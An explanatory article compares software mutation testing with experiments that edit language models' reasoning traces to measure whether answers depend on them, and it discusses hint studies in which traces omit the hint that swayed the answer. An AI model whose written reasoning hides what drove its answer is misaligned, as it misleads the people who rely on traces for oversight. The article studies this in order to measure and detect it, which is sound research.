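# Mutation testing methods applied to checking whether model answers depend on reasoning

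## Background: mutation testing and edited reasoning traces

Mutation testing checks how good a set of software tests is. An engineer takes a working program, makes one small change to it, such as turning a plus sign into a minus sign, and runs the tests again. If a test now fails, the tests are sensitive to that change. If every test still passes, they have missed it and would presumably miss a real bug of the same kind. *Mutation 2000*, by Offutt and Untch, traces the idea to a term paper that Richard Lipton wrote for a class in 1971.

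Researchers who study language models use a similar method. A model often writes out step-by-step reasoning before it answers a question, but that text may not reflect how it reached the answer. To check, experimenters edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic set of such checks in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They did not draw on mutation testing or its vocabulary, but the comparison is useful because software engineers have had five decades to learn which changes are worth making and when to trust the resulting score.

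### A small program and its mutants

Take a function that adds a delivery fee of 5 to any order under 50:

```
def total(price):
    fee = 5 if price < 50 else 0
    return price + fee
```

Its test suite, the set of checks a programmer runs on it, has two tests, and both pass. One checks that `total(20)` returns 25, and the other checks that `total(80)` returns 80.

A *mutant* is a copy of the program with a deliberate change in it, and a *mutation operator* is a rule for making such copies. One common operator swaps one arithmetic sign for another, which here changes the last line to `return price - fee`. The first test now fails because the result is 15 instead of the expected 25. The second test still passes because its fee is zero, so adding and subtracting it give the same result. A mutant is *killed* if at least one test fails, so the first test kills this one.

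Another common rule swaps one comparison operator for another. Suppose it changes `price < 50` to `price <= 50`. An order of 20 still costs 25 and an order of 80 still costs 80, so both tests pass and the mutant *survives*. The two versions differ only for an order of exactly 50, where the original charges no fee and the mutant charges 5. Neither test tries that value, and a third test that expects `total(50)` to return 50 would fill this gap.

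The two original tests run every line of the function and exercise both sides of the condition, so a coverage report, which records only which code the tests have run, would have shown nothing wrong. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, count this among the weaknesses of coverage, since code counts as covered however poorly its result is checked.

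Some mutants no test could ever kill. Change the last line to `return fee + price` and the text of the program differs while its behaviour stays exactly the same. This is an *equivalent mutant*, one whose change makes no difference to the correct behaviour, so that it ought to survive. It would be unfair to count it against the tests, and the usual definition of the *mutation score* leaves it out:

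mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

With the two original tests, the three mutants above give a score of 1/2. The third test raises it to 2/2. If the equivalent mutant had stayed in the denominator, the score could not have risen above 2/3, however many tests the programmer added.

Authors do not always use this definition. In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, Jia and Harman use it when they set out the theory, but their introduction gives a looser ratio of detected faults to all the faults the tester planted. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, also divide by all mutants, but warn that equivalent ones skew the result. The stricter definition is hard to apply in practice because, as Jia and Harman note, no automatic procedure can identify every equivalent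 mutant. For most real programs, the denominator is therefore partly an estimate.

Mutation testing changes the program and keeps the tests fixed, but the score measures the quality of the tests. Offutt and Untch call a test set that kills every non-equivalent mutant *adequate relative to the mutants*. The qualifier matters because a different set of mutants could expose gaps in the tests that the first set could not.

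Developers in industry can use mutation testing without working towards a score, as they do at Google. Petrović and colleagues, who describe Google's practice, consider the score hard to act on. When they wrote, Google's system had generated 14.7 million mutants for some 660,000 code changes. During code review, developers see at most seven surviving mutants per file, each a concrete suggestion for a missing test.

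### The two assumptions of 1978

Mutation testing uses tiny changes to a program to judge whether tests can catch real bugs, though most of the ways a program can be wrong are messier than one altered symbol. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, which later authors usually cite as the start of the field, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) based the method on two assumptions.

The *competent programmer hypothesis* says that programmers write nearly correct programs. A faulty program is then a few small changes away from the correct one, so small changes are the right kind of fault to imitate. The *coupling effect* is the claim that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones. For example, a version of the delivery function with both harmful changes, the wrong sign and the wrong comparison, has a more complex fault than either mutant, but the test that kills the wrong-sign mutant also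 kills the combination. DeMillo and colleagues claimed only that this happens "in many cases", and valued it because it saves work.

Two years later Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, put the reasoning in a form precise enough to check. Let *f* be the function that the program is supposed to compute, let *P* be the program, and let *N* be the set of programs close to *P*. The competent programmer hypothesis then says that either *P* computes *f*, or some program in *N* does. Now suppose a tester finds a finite set of test inputs *D* with two properties:

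1. *P* gives the correct output on every input in *D*.
2. Every program in *N* either computes the same function as *P* or gives a different output from *P* on at least one input in *D*.

It follows that *P* is correct. Suppose the correct program is some neighbour *Q*. Both *P* and *Q* give the right output on all of *D*, so by the second property they compute the same function, which makes *P* correct too. Budd and colleagues describe the method as one of "eliminating the alternatives". Tests support a program by ruling out the other programs that its author might have meant to write.

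The neighbourhood *N* is usually far too large to test in full. Budd and colleagues observed a coupling effect, in which tests that eliminate a small subset of *N*, the mutants very close to *P*, often eliminate the rest as well. This effect is not logically guaranteed for programs in general, and the evidence for it comes mostly from experiments, which have been broadly favourable for small programs. The conclusion that *P* is correct therefore depends on two assumptions, that *N* contains a correct program and that the mutants adequately represent *N*.

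### Reasoning traces and the first tests on them

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked "4 boxes of 6 pens, 5 pens returned, how many remain sold?" might write the trace "4 x 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 19; the answer is 19" and then answer 19.

The trace may be the calculation that produced the answer. But the question is easy, and a capable model could arrive at 19 without any written working and produce the arithmetic because solutions to such questions usually include it. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning that comes before an answer need not have caused it.

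Dependence and faithfulness are easy to confuse. *Dependence* means that the answer would have been different if the trace had been different in a relevant way. *Faithfulness* means that the trace accurately represents the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for faithfulness. For a reasoning step to be faithful, the model's internal activity must encode the content of the step, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. A model could follow its trace exactly even though the trace omits whatever led the model to write it. Lanham and colleagues wanted to learn about faithfulness, but their experiments change the text and record the answer, so they most directly measure dependence.

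Lanham and colleagues began with three ways a trace could be unfaithful and designed tests to rule out each. The reasoning might be *post hoc*, written after the conclusion was settled. The benefit of reasoning might come from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text says. Or the model might encode useful information in its choice of words, in a way human readers would not notice. This is again an argument by elimination, but Lanham and colleagues say they do not know whether their list of hypotheses is complete, whereas Budd and colleagues could define the set of alternatives before they started eliminating.

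The experimenters mainly tested a language model with 175 billion parameters, tuned with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections: AQuA (algebra word problems), LogiQA (logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), and three sets of school science questions, OpenBookQA and the easy and challenge portions of ARC. For each question, the experimenters sampled 100 traces, then added a fixed prompt to request the single most likely answer. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six, so the three-step pens trace is not unusually short.

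The pens question shows how the tests work. In *early answering*, the experimenter cuts the trace off after each step and asks for an immediate answer, first with no reasoning, then with only "4 x 6 = 24", and so on to the end. A model that answers 19 with no reasoning did not need the written steps. Lanham and colleagues treat an answer that no longer changes as a sign that the remaining reasoning is post hoc.

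*Adding mistakes* comes closest to mutation testing as engineers know it. A second model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, say "4 x 6 = 26". The experimenter discards everything after that sentence and lets the original model write the rest anew. If the model goes on to "26 - 5 = 21" and answers 21, the edit has changed the answer, and in the language of mutation testing the mutant is dead. If the answer is still 19, the mutant has survived. (The rewriting model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, by the experimenters' own estimate.)

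In one real example from Lanham and colleagues, the model must find what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After an edit lowered the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The original answer of 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%, although Lanham and colleagues present the model's choice as the nearest option. If the model had picked the nearest option, it would have returned to the original answer, and the edit would have appeared to have no effect even though the model had followed it at every step.

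In the *paraphrasing* test, a model that has not seen the question rewords the beginning of the trace, for instance as "four boxes of six make twenty-four pens", and the original model continues from there. If accuracy depended on information hidden in the original wording, it should fall, but it stayed almost the same on nearly all tasks. The *filler tokens* test replaces the whole trace with dots, up to the length of the longest trace sampled for that question, to check whether the additional computation alone raises accuracy. It did not, and accuracy dropped slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

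### The area over the curve

For each task, early answering yields one result for every point where the experimenter cuts the trace. To summarize these results, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave the same answer as it did with its complete trace, against the share of the trace it could see. If the reasoning never affects the answer, the line is flat at 100%. The more the answer depends on later steps, the further the line falls below 100%. The *area over the curve* is the space between the line and the 100% mark, on a scale where 0 means no cut ever changed an answer.

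Suppose that, over many three-step traces, the model matches its final answer 40% of the time with no steps visible, 60% with one, 90% with two and 100% with all three. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.95) / 3, or about 0.73, and an area over it of about 0.27. Lanham and colleagues computed the area over the curve for each trace length and averaged the results, weighting each length by how common it was. They did the same for adding mistakes, using the position of the mistake instead of the position of the cut.

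In mutation testing terms, the measure is close to a mutation score averaged over positions in the trace, but with equivalent mutants still included. Averaging also loses information about which cut positions change the answers. A task where every answer changes when the cut falls in the first half of the trace, and none changes when it falls later, can have the same area as a task where half the answers change wherever the cut falls.

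| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

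The results vary widely between tasks. For early answering, the area ranges from 0.44 on AQuA to 0.02 on ARC Easy, and for adding mistakes, from 0.52 to 0.07. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. Adding mistakes gives a higher figure than early answering on every task, but the two tests rank the tasks almost identically, which is some evidence that they measure the same thing.

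A model's answers can also depend on its reasoning trace even when reasoning does little or nothing to improve accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest area on both tests, yet reasoning improved accuracy there by only about one percentage point. On HellaSwag, the model did worse with reasoning than without it, but its answers depended on the trace about as much as on MMLU, where reasoning helped.

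Lanham and colleagues suspected that the model relied on its reasoning when it could not do the task without it. They compared models of different sizes by how often the answer changed between no reasoning and full reasoning, a measure that needs less computation. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They then tested addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, whose difficulty they could control. Answers changed less often as the model grew, and less often on easier sums. They conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. The evidence better supports the claim that larger models' answers depend less on what they have written, and for a question as easy as the one about pens, a strong model may not need its trace at all.

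### From prompted models to reasoning models

In these experiments, a prompt told the model to think step by step. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often check their work along the way. Researchers have adapted the tests to these models. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) builds on early answering by tracking how a model's predicted answer shifts as the trace grows. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) expands the adding-mistakes test to cover five kinds of corruption, including arithmetic errors, wrong unit conversions and skipped steps. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint into the thinking of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. It uses 100 responses per question in each condition to help distinguish a change in the answers from ordinary variation.

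The largest of these experiments suggests that reasoning models are robust to edits in their reasoning traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) applied seven kinds of edit at five points in the traces of nine open-weight models. They used only problems that all nine models had solved, and sampled eight continuations of each edited trace. In most conditions the models recovered the correct answer almost every time, though less reliably when the edit came early. Some edits made the trace more than three times as long.

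Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, alter one step of a reasoning trace, cut the trace there and have the model continue. They contrast this test of whether wrong reasoning constrains what follows with the 2023 early-answering test, which checks whether a model needs its reasoning. Their procedure closely resembles the older test of adding mistakes, but they also classify how the model behaves after the edit. If the problem is 4 x 6 - 5 and the edited step reads "4 x 6 = 26", the model may continue with 24 as though the error were not there, point out the error and correct it, or subtract 5 from 26 and answer 21. The first two behaviors both lead to 19, so the final answer alone does not distinguish them.

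## What plays the part of program, test and mutant, and what a changed answer shows

In software, the program and its tests are usually in separate files. A reasoning check has no such division among its parts, which are a question, a trace, a model that wrote the trace and now reads it back, an edit, and a rule for judging the result. There are at least two sensible ways to assign the roles of program, test and mutant, and the choice determines what has failed when a mutant survives.

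### The trace as the program

In the more obvious mapping, already applied to the pens question, the trace is the program, an edited trace is a mutant, the model that reads it is the test, and a changed answer is a kill.

This fits the mistake-adding experiments well, but researchers draw a different lesson from a survivor than engineers do. To an engineer, a surviving mutant is a reason to write another test, as with the order of exactly 50. In a reasoning check, the model takes the place of the test, and the researchers want to learn about the model. Lanham and colleagues take a changed answer as a sign that the model is probably not ignoring its reasoning, and an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning is post hoc. They therefore treat a survivor as a finding about the model, and it doesn't prompt anyone to improve the set of edits, which is the measuring instrument here.

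Tests and models also have different purposes. A test is meant to detect faults, so it has failed if it misses one, but a model that answers 19 despite "4 x 6 = 26" in its trace has answered the question as its users want. Von Recum and colleagues count this outcome as robustness. The same surviving mutant is therefore a failure in one study and a success in another, depending on what the researchers think the model should do with a damaged trace.

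Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, examine earlier attempts to apply mutation testing to neural networks and doubt that many of them were mutation testing at all. They compare training a network to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes. The training data are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer, and the trained network is the program. On this view, researchers who made "mutants" by mislabeling a few training examples had changed the tests instead of the program, and only changes to an already trained network clearly fit the classical method. Panichella and Liem ask anyone who extends the method to state what the program is, what the tests are, which system is under test, and what would count as a realistic and a small mutant.

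Treating the trace as the program keeps program and test separate only if the experimenter leaves the rest of the trace unchanged after the edit and asks the same model for an answer. This is a *frozen continuation*. In a *regenerated continuation*, which Lanham and colleagues used for adding mistakes, the model regenerates everything after the edit. The test therefore rewrites much of the program before running it, which no ordinary software test does.

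The model is an unusual test because, even with a frozen continuation, it has access to the question and may be able to work out the answer without the trace. The equivalent software test of `total(20)` would add 20 and 5 itself and never call the function. An engineer would discard that test because it would pass on every mutant.

Planted errors may also be unrealistic. A good software mutant imitates a mistake that a competent programmer might make. In a reasoning trace, the model takes the programmer's place, but the planted error usually comes from another model or a fixed rule. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn that deleting or rewording steps can produce a trace that the model would be unlikely to write. The model's answer may then change because the text is unfamiliar, whether or not the step mattered. They regard separating these two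 explanations as an open problem.

An earlier study, *MILE* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2024), applied mutation testing to in-context learning, in which a model handles a new case by following solved examples in its prompt. Here the program is the model together with its prompt, which contains 20 solved examples, and the mutants are prompts with edited examples. Six operators make 20 mutants each, for a total of 120 per prompt. They change a label to a wrong one, replace a label with a meaningless symbol, cut an input in half, shuffle the examples, swap in an example from an unrelated task, or repeat an example. The test suite is a set of labelled questions that the model answers correctly with the original prompt, and a mutant is dead if the model, given that mutant, gets any of them wrong.

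The score therefore measures the quality of the question set, and surviving mutants indicate weak tests, as they do in software. Across three models and five tasks, question sets with a balanced mix of classes killed 67.6% of the mutants on average, and lopsided sets killed 44.2%. This result matches Wei and colleagues' prior assumption that balanced sets were better.

It is reasonable to treat the prompt as program because it is part of what runs each time the system answers, though Panichella and Liem's reasoning could support the objection that solved examples are closer to training data, and so to tests. The shuffling operator is harder to defend because the order of the examples is irrelevant to the task, so a shuffled prompt looks more like an equivalent mutant than a fault. Yet shuffling had the largest effect, with 58.8% of test questions answered wrongly under at least one of the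 20 shuffles, compared with 13.2% for shortened inputs. Wei and colleagues include it because a question whose answer changes with the order probably lies near the model's decision boundary, and they consider such questions good tests.

### The check as the test suite

Mutation testing can also test whether a faithfulness check detects unfaithful traces. In this other mapping, the program is a model or trace already known to be faithful, the mutants are versions known to be unfaithful, and the test suite is the whole check, including its edits and scoring rule. The check kills a mutant by flagging it. A surviving mutant counts against the check, just as it would count against a test suite in software.

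This mapping meets Panichella and Liem's demands more easily, because the researcher changes the model or trace and assesses a check that stays fixed. But it is hard to know which traces are faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that human judgement cannot supply the ground truth, so a researcher who wants known cases has to build models whose reasoning is fixed in advance.

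Researchers have done something similar with judges, language models that check whether a record of some work is sound. *C2-Faith* (2026) takes mathematical solutions in which human raters had approved every step, replaces one middle step with a plausible but illogical rewrite, and tests whether judges can detect it.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handles every case correctly, then planted single faults in its runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. An 8-billion-parameter judge model flagged 99% of the 300 faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its high mutation score does not show that it could tell faulty runs from clean ones. A larger judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. In four categories of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34%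 and 76% of the faulty runs, although it had no way to detect the faults, and it flagged the clean originals at the same rate.

Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faults, which gives zero for those four categories. In software, a convention serves the same purpose, since a test can kill a mutant only if it passed on the original program. A faithfulness check needs an equivalent rule, because a check that flagged every trace as unfaithful would kill every unfaithful mutant and still be useless.

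Mohammadi cites mutation testing as a precedent, but plants faults in an agent's actions to test judges. As of December 2026, no published study appears to name mutation testing as the model for checks that edit reasoning. The most similar work on reasoning borrows from *metamorphic testing*, a technique for software whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the inputs and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as they should.

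Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, treats a trace as a program. In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model, a small one from 2023, wrote 16 x 3 = 48, 48 - 3 = 45, 45 - 4 = 41 and 2 x 41 = 82. The arithmetic is correct, but the plan is wrong and the answer should be 18. Hegde turns the trace into a formula, changes the price in the question to $5, and runs the formula, which gives 205. The model answered 450 to the new question, so the trace does not describe a procedure that the model applies consistently.

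Hegde changes the question and keeps the trace, the reverse of what mutation testing would do. Across 847 questions, traces that passed this test were correct 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% overall. However, the test also rejected 45.5% of the correct traces, so failing it is weak evidence against any single trace.

| Setting | Program | What changes | Test | What a survivor counts against |
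|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The code | One piece of code | The test suite | The test suite |
| Trace as program | The reasoning trace | One step | The model reading the trace | The model |
| MILE | The model and its prompt | The solved examples | Labelled questions | The set of questions |
| Check as test suite | A model or trace known to be faithful | Its faithfulness | The faithfulness check | The check |

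The trace-as-program mapping describes what experimenters do when they edit a trace. Whether the result measures faithfulness depends on the check and on how they define faithfulness.

### Dependence without faithfulness, and faithfulness without dependence

The usual definition of a faithful explanation, as one that accurately represents the process behind the answer, comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which predates tests of chains of thought. They separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. A plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst kind for a judge who relies on a model to predict reoffending. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected strict faithfulness to be unattainable in practice, because any explanation simplifies, and they asked for a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no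 one.

Edits measure an answer's dependence on the trace and are not part of this definition. Dependence takes two forms. A trace is *necessary* for an answer if the model would not have given that answer without it. It is *sufficient* if supplying the trace produces the answer even where the model would otherwise have answered differently. Deleting a trace tests necessity, and moving it into a new setting tests sufficiency. A model that can do the pens sum without written working does not need its trace, but it might still follow a false trace to 21 if given one.

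Suppose that a model internally multiplies 4 by 6 and subtracts 5 before it writes anything, and then writes down exactly those steps. The written trace is faithful to the model's computation, but the answer does not depend on it, so the model will still answer 19 however the experimenter damages the trace.

Existing definitions conflict on this case. Li and colleagues require the internal encoding of a step to contribute to the output, and here it does. Barez and colleagues list four conditions for faithfulness, including that each step be causally relevant. They consider a step irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, so this trace fails. But they also define a faithful explanation as a correct simplified causal model of the underlying computation, and the trace is one. A trace can accurately describe computation that doesn't depend on the written words,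 so the relevance condition seems stricter than their own definition requires.

In the opposite case, a model follows a trace it would never have written itself. Given "4 x 6 = 26; 26 - 5 = 21", it answers 21. The text was clearly enough to change the answer, but this shows only how the model treats text that someone else wrote. When it wrote its own trace and answered 19, it may have settled on 19 before writing the arithmetic.

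### Traces that omit a hint

A harder case is a trace that determines the answer but leaves out something that shaped the trace. Researchers create this case by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer and its trace doesn't mention the hint, they call the trace unfaithful. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

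In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to the 2025 version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, arguing that this test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model computes across many components at once, and a trace has to compress that computation into a sequence of words, so it will leave something out.

In one of their experiments, the hint reads "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option the model had not chosen. They also tried hiding the answer in metadata and marking it with black squares. In three small models, at least 80% of the traces that accompanied a switch counted as unfaithful. To find out whether these traces were mere decoration, Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which the hint could reach the answer. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint, let *c* and *c*ₕ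 be the traces the model writes for each, and let *p* be the probability it gives to the hinted option. Then, averaged over questions:

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the old trace. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves out the hint but uses the trace that the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 10% with the original question and trace, 30% with only the hint added, and 50% with only the trace replaced. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, so most of the hint's influence acts through a trace that never mentions a professor.

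With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two of the sets, but smaller for gemma-3-4b on two. In Qwen-3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the metadata hint produced a negative indirect effect, meaning that the traces written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

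These experiments move a trace into a new setting, so they test sufficiency. They show that a trace can affect the answer even if it omits the hint, but they do not show whether the trace is accurate. A model might invent several reasons for option B because of the professor's remark, and those reasons might then push it towards B. The indirect effect would be large, but a reader would still get the wrong idea of why the model chose B. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that the absence of hint words does not prove unfaithfulness.

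Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint and 16 traces, the estimate reached almost 90% for gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For the other two kinds of hint, it hardly rose as *k* increased. They take the rise as a sign that the model was reasoning about the hint all along but often left it out, and they argue that occasional, random mentions would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint. But if traces are independent, a 13% chance of a mention in each gives an 89% chance over 16 traces, while a 0.5% chance gives only 8%. Different rates of mention could therefore explain why the estimate rose for one kind of hint and not the others, and anyone who reads a single trace would still find no mention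 of the hint most of the time.

The model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against their own annotations. Their findings held when they repeated the comparisons with other faithfulness measures on traces containing none of the hint's words.

In their November 2026 version, Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. They also keep completeness as a condition of faithfulness, so the dispute is partly about what the word should cover. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposed graded notion of faithfulness describes a trace that omits a hint better than the label "faithful" or "unfaithful" does. The omission makes the trace less accurate, and how much less depends on how strongly the hint influenced the answer.

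### From an unchanged answer to an unfaithful trace

Researchers who treat surviving edits as evidence of unfaithfulness rely on an argument that they rarely write out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. The edit altered something that bears on the correct answer.
2. A model that used the edited step would have given a different answer.
3. The model gave the same answer, so it did not use the edited step.
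4. If it did not use the edited step, it had not used the original step either.
5. If the original step played no part in producing the answer, the trace misrepresents how the model reached it.
6. The trace is therefore unfaithful.

The experimenter has the most control over premise 1, and can support it by choosing edits that are not equivalent mutants. Premise 2 is less secure because a model can use the edited step without changing its answer. It may correct the false step, or it may follow the step and still end on the original answer because that is the nearest option.

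Premise 4 fails when the model has a backup. Barez and colleagues describe this redundancy in language models. To find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 x 12 = 144, carry out a procedure and match the problem to similar ones it has seen. When researchers block one route, another can take over, which some call the *Hydra effect*. The edited step may therefore have contributed to the original answer even if the answer stays the same after the edit, although Barez and colleagues conclude that the step was causally irrelevant.

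Premise 5 fails for the model that works out the answer internally and accurately reports how it did so. The written step describes the reasoning correctly, even though it did not affect the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank make a related objection to the corrupted-trace test. The test assumes that the model needs its trace to answer correctly, but Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning often improved accuracy only slightly. When a model can answer from the question alone, the test cannot show whether the model is being faithful to the trace or to the question.

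Parcalabescu and Frank also object more broadly that tests of this kind compare a model's outputs with its other outputs and never examine its internal workings. In their view, such tests measure *self-consistency*, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might produce its answers and explanations by different internal processes and still keep the two in agreement. When they ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave different results, which would be surprising if all of them measured one underlying property.

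They are right that self-consistency is not sufficient, but their claim that it is necessary is harder to reconcile with their own criticism of the corrupted-trace test. A model fails that test if it ignores a planted error, even if its original report of how it reached its answer was faithful.

An unchanged answer therefore supports only the conclusion that the answer did not depend on this step under this edit. If the answer changes, the edit made a difference, provided that the answer would not have changed anyway on a second sampling. To conclude that the original trace was faithful, a researcher would also have to show that the model was not just reacting to unfamiliar text, that it had used its original trace in the same way as the edited one, and that the original trace left out nothing important.

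### Four idealised readers

It helps to know what an edit would reveal about a model whose way of reading is simple and known. Four imaginary readers cover the main possibilities:

- The *follower* carries out the steps as written and gives the answer they imply, right or wrong.
- The *ignorer* works from the question alone and gives the same answer whatever the trace contains.
- The *copier* finds the answer stated in the trace and repeats it without regard to the steps.
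- The *corrector* recomputes each step, replaces any that are wrong, and gives the answer that the repaired trace implies.

On the original pens trace, all four answer 19 (assuming the ignorer can do the sum). If the trace is changed to "4 x 6 = 26; 26 - 5 = 21; the answer is 17", the follower answers 21, the copier answers 17, and the ignorer and the corrector both answer 19. An experimenter could separate the last two by using a question too hard to answer without help, because the corrector would benefit from the sound steps in the trace and the ignorer would not.

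The labels ignorer, follower and corrector describe behaviour and don't establish whether a trace is faithful. An ignorer's trace may be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer or an invented one. A follower may use every step of its trace even though a hidden hint shaped that trace. A corrector may fix errors without mentioning the corrections. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in a later step without mentioning the change.

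It also matters which new answer a model gives. If the pens model reads "4 x 6 = 26", answers of 21 and 12 both count as kills, but only 21 is what a follower would give. An answer of 12 means the edit has disturbed the model in some other way. The experiments in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) were designed around this difference. Twelve models had to write structured intermediate work, such as a checklist for grading a chemistry answer, and then give the decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. Flipping an entry in the checklist therefore implies exactly one new grade.

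Before any edit, the models' decisions often agreed with their own intermediate work. Somov and colleagues then measured how often a decision agreed both before and after the edit, and average agreement was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on three of the four tasks. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, agreement fell from 66% to 24% when the model had to predict a short program's output from an edited record of the program's variables. The program and its input were still in view, so the model could have ignored the record and computed the output directly. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, agreement fell only from 70% to 64% on chemistry grading, where the grade is hard to reach without the checklist. The gap largely disappeared when the models passed their intermediate work to an external tool that applied the rule, because the tool is built to follow that work.

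Somov and colleagues also compared edits that introduced an error with edits that corrected one. A corrector would resist the errors and accept the corrections, but most of the models followed the errors more reliably than the corrections. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the experimenters could make corrections only where a model's own work had been wrong, and those were probably the harder cases.

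## Choosing which edits to make

Changing an entry in a model's checklist, deleting the entry and cutting the checklist short would each test something different. Software engineers had to think early on about which edits to make, because even a small program yields more mutants than they could practically run.

### How software researchers choose operators

Most mutation tools follow syntactic rules. For each rule, the tool finds every place in the code with a certain form and makes every substitution the rule allows. Mothra, a system for testing Fortran programs, had 22 of these rules, called mutation operators, which its developers had refined over ten years from studies of programmers' mistakes. It produced 44 mutants of a three-line function that returns the smaller of two numbers.

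In *An Experimental Determination of Sufficient Mutation Operators* (1996), Offutt, Lee and colleagues looked for the smallest set of operators that could replace the full set of 22. Eleven operators replace one variable or constant with another. These produce most of the mutants because they try many replacements everywhere the program uses a variable or constant. Five modify expressions by changing arithmetic signs, comparisons or logical connectives, or by inserting a minus sign or an absolute value. The other six change or delete whole statements.

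The experimenters took ten programs of 10 to 48 statements. For each, they built tests that killed every non-equivalent mutant from a reduced set of operators, then ran those tests against the mutants from all 22 operators. Tests built on the five expression operators killed 99.5% of the full set of mutants on average, and building them took 78% fewer mutants. Tests built on the other 17 operators averaged 97.3%, but killed only 80.7% of the mutants of a program that finds the median of three integers.

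Many mutants are redundant because tests that kill other mutants also kill them. In the delivery-fee function, the test that checks whether `total(20)` returns 25 kills the wrong-sign mutant, which an expression operator produces. The same test would also kill a mutant that changes the fee from 5 to 6, so leaving out the operators that change constants loses nothing here.

The five operators are sufficient only relative to the other 17, because Offutt and colleagues measured their tests against artificial faults instead of real bugs. More than a decade later, researchers still considered it an open question whether choosing operators carefully works better than randomly sampling from all mutants.

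A similar experiment on reasoning traces would check whether a model's response to one kind of edit predicts its response to the others. Changing a number is among the most common edits to traces and resembles the operators that Offutt and colleagues could drop. Their finding that tests for one kind of fault also catch another doesn't justify dropping number changes from reasoning checks, because a model that accepts a wrong number might still reject a wrong inference.

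### Mutants written by language models

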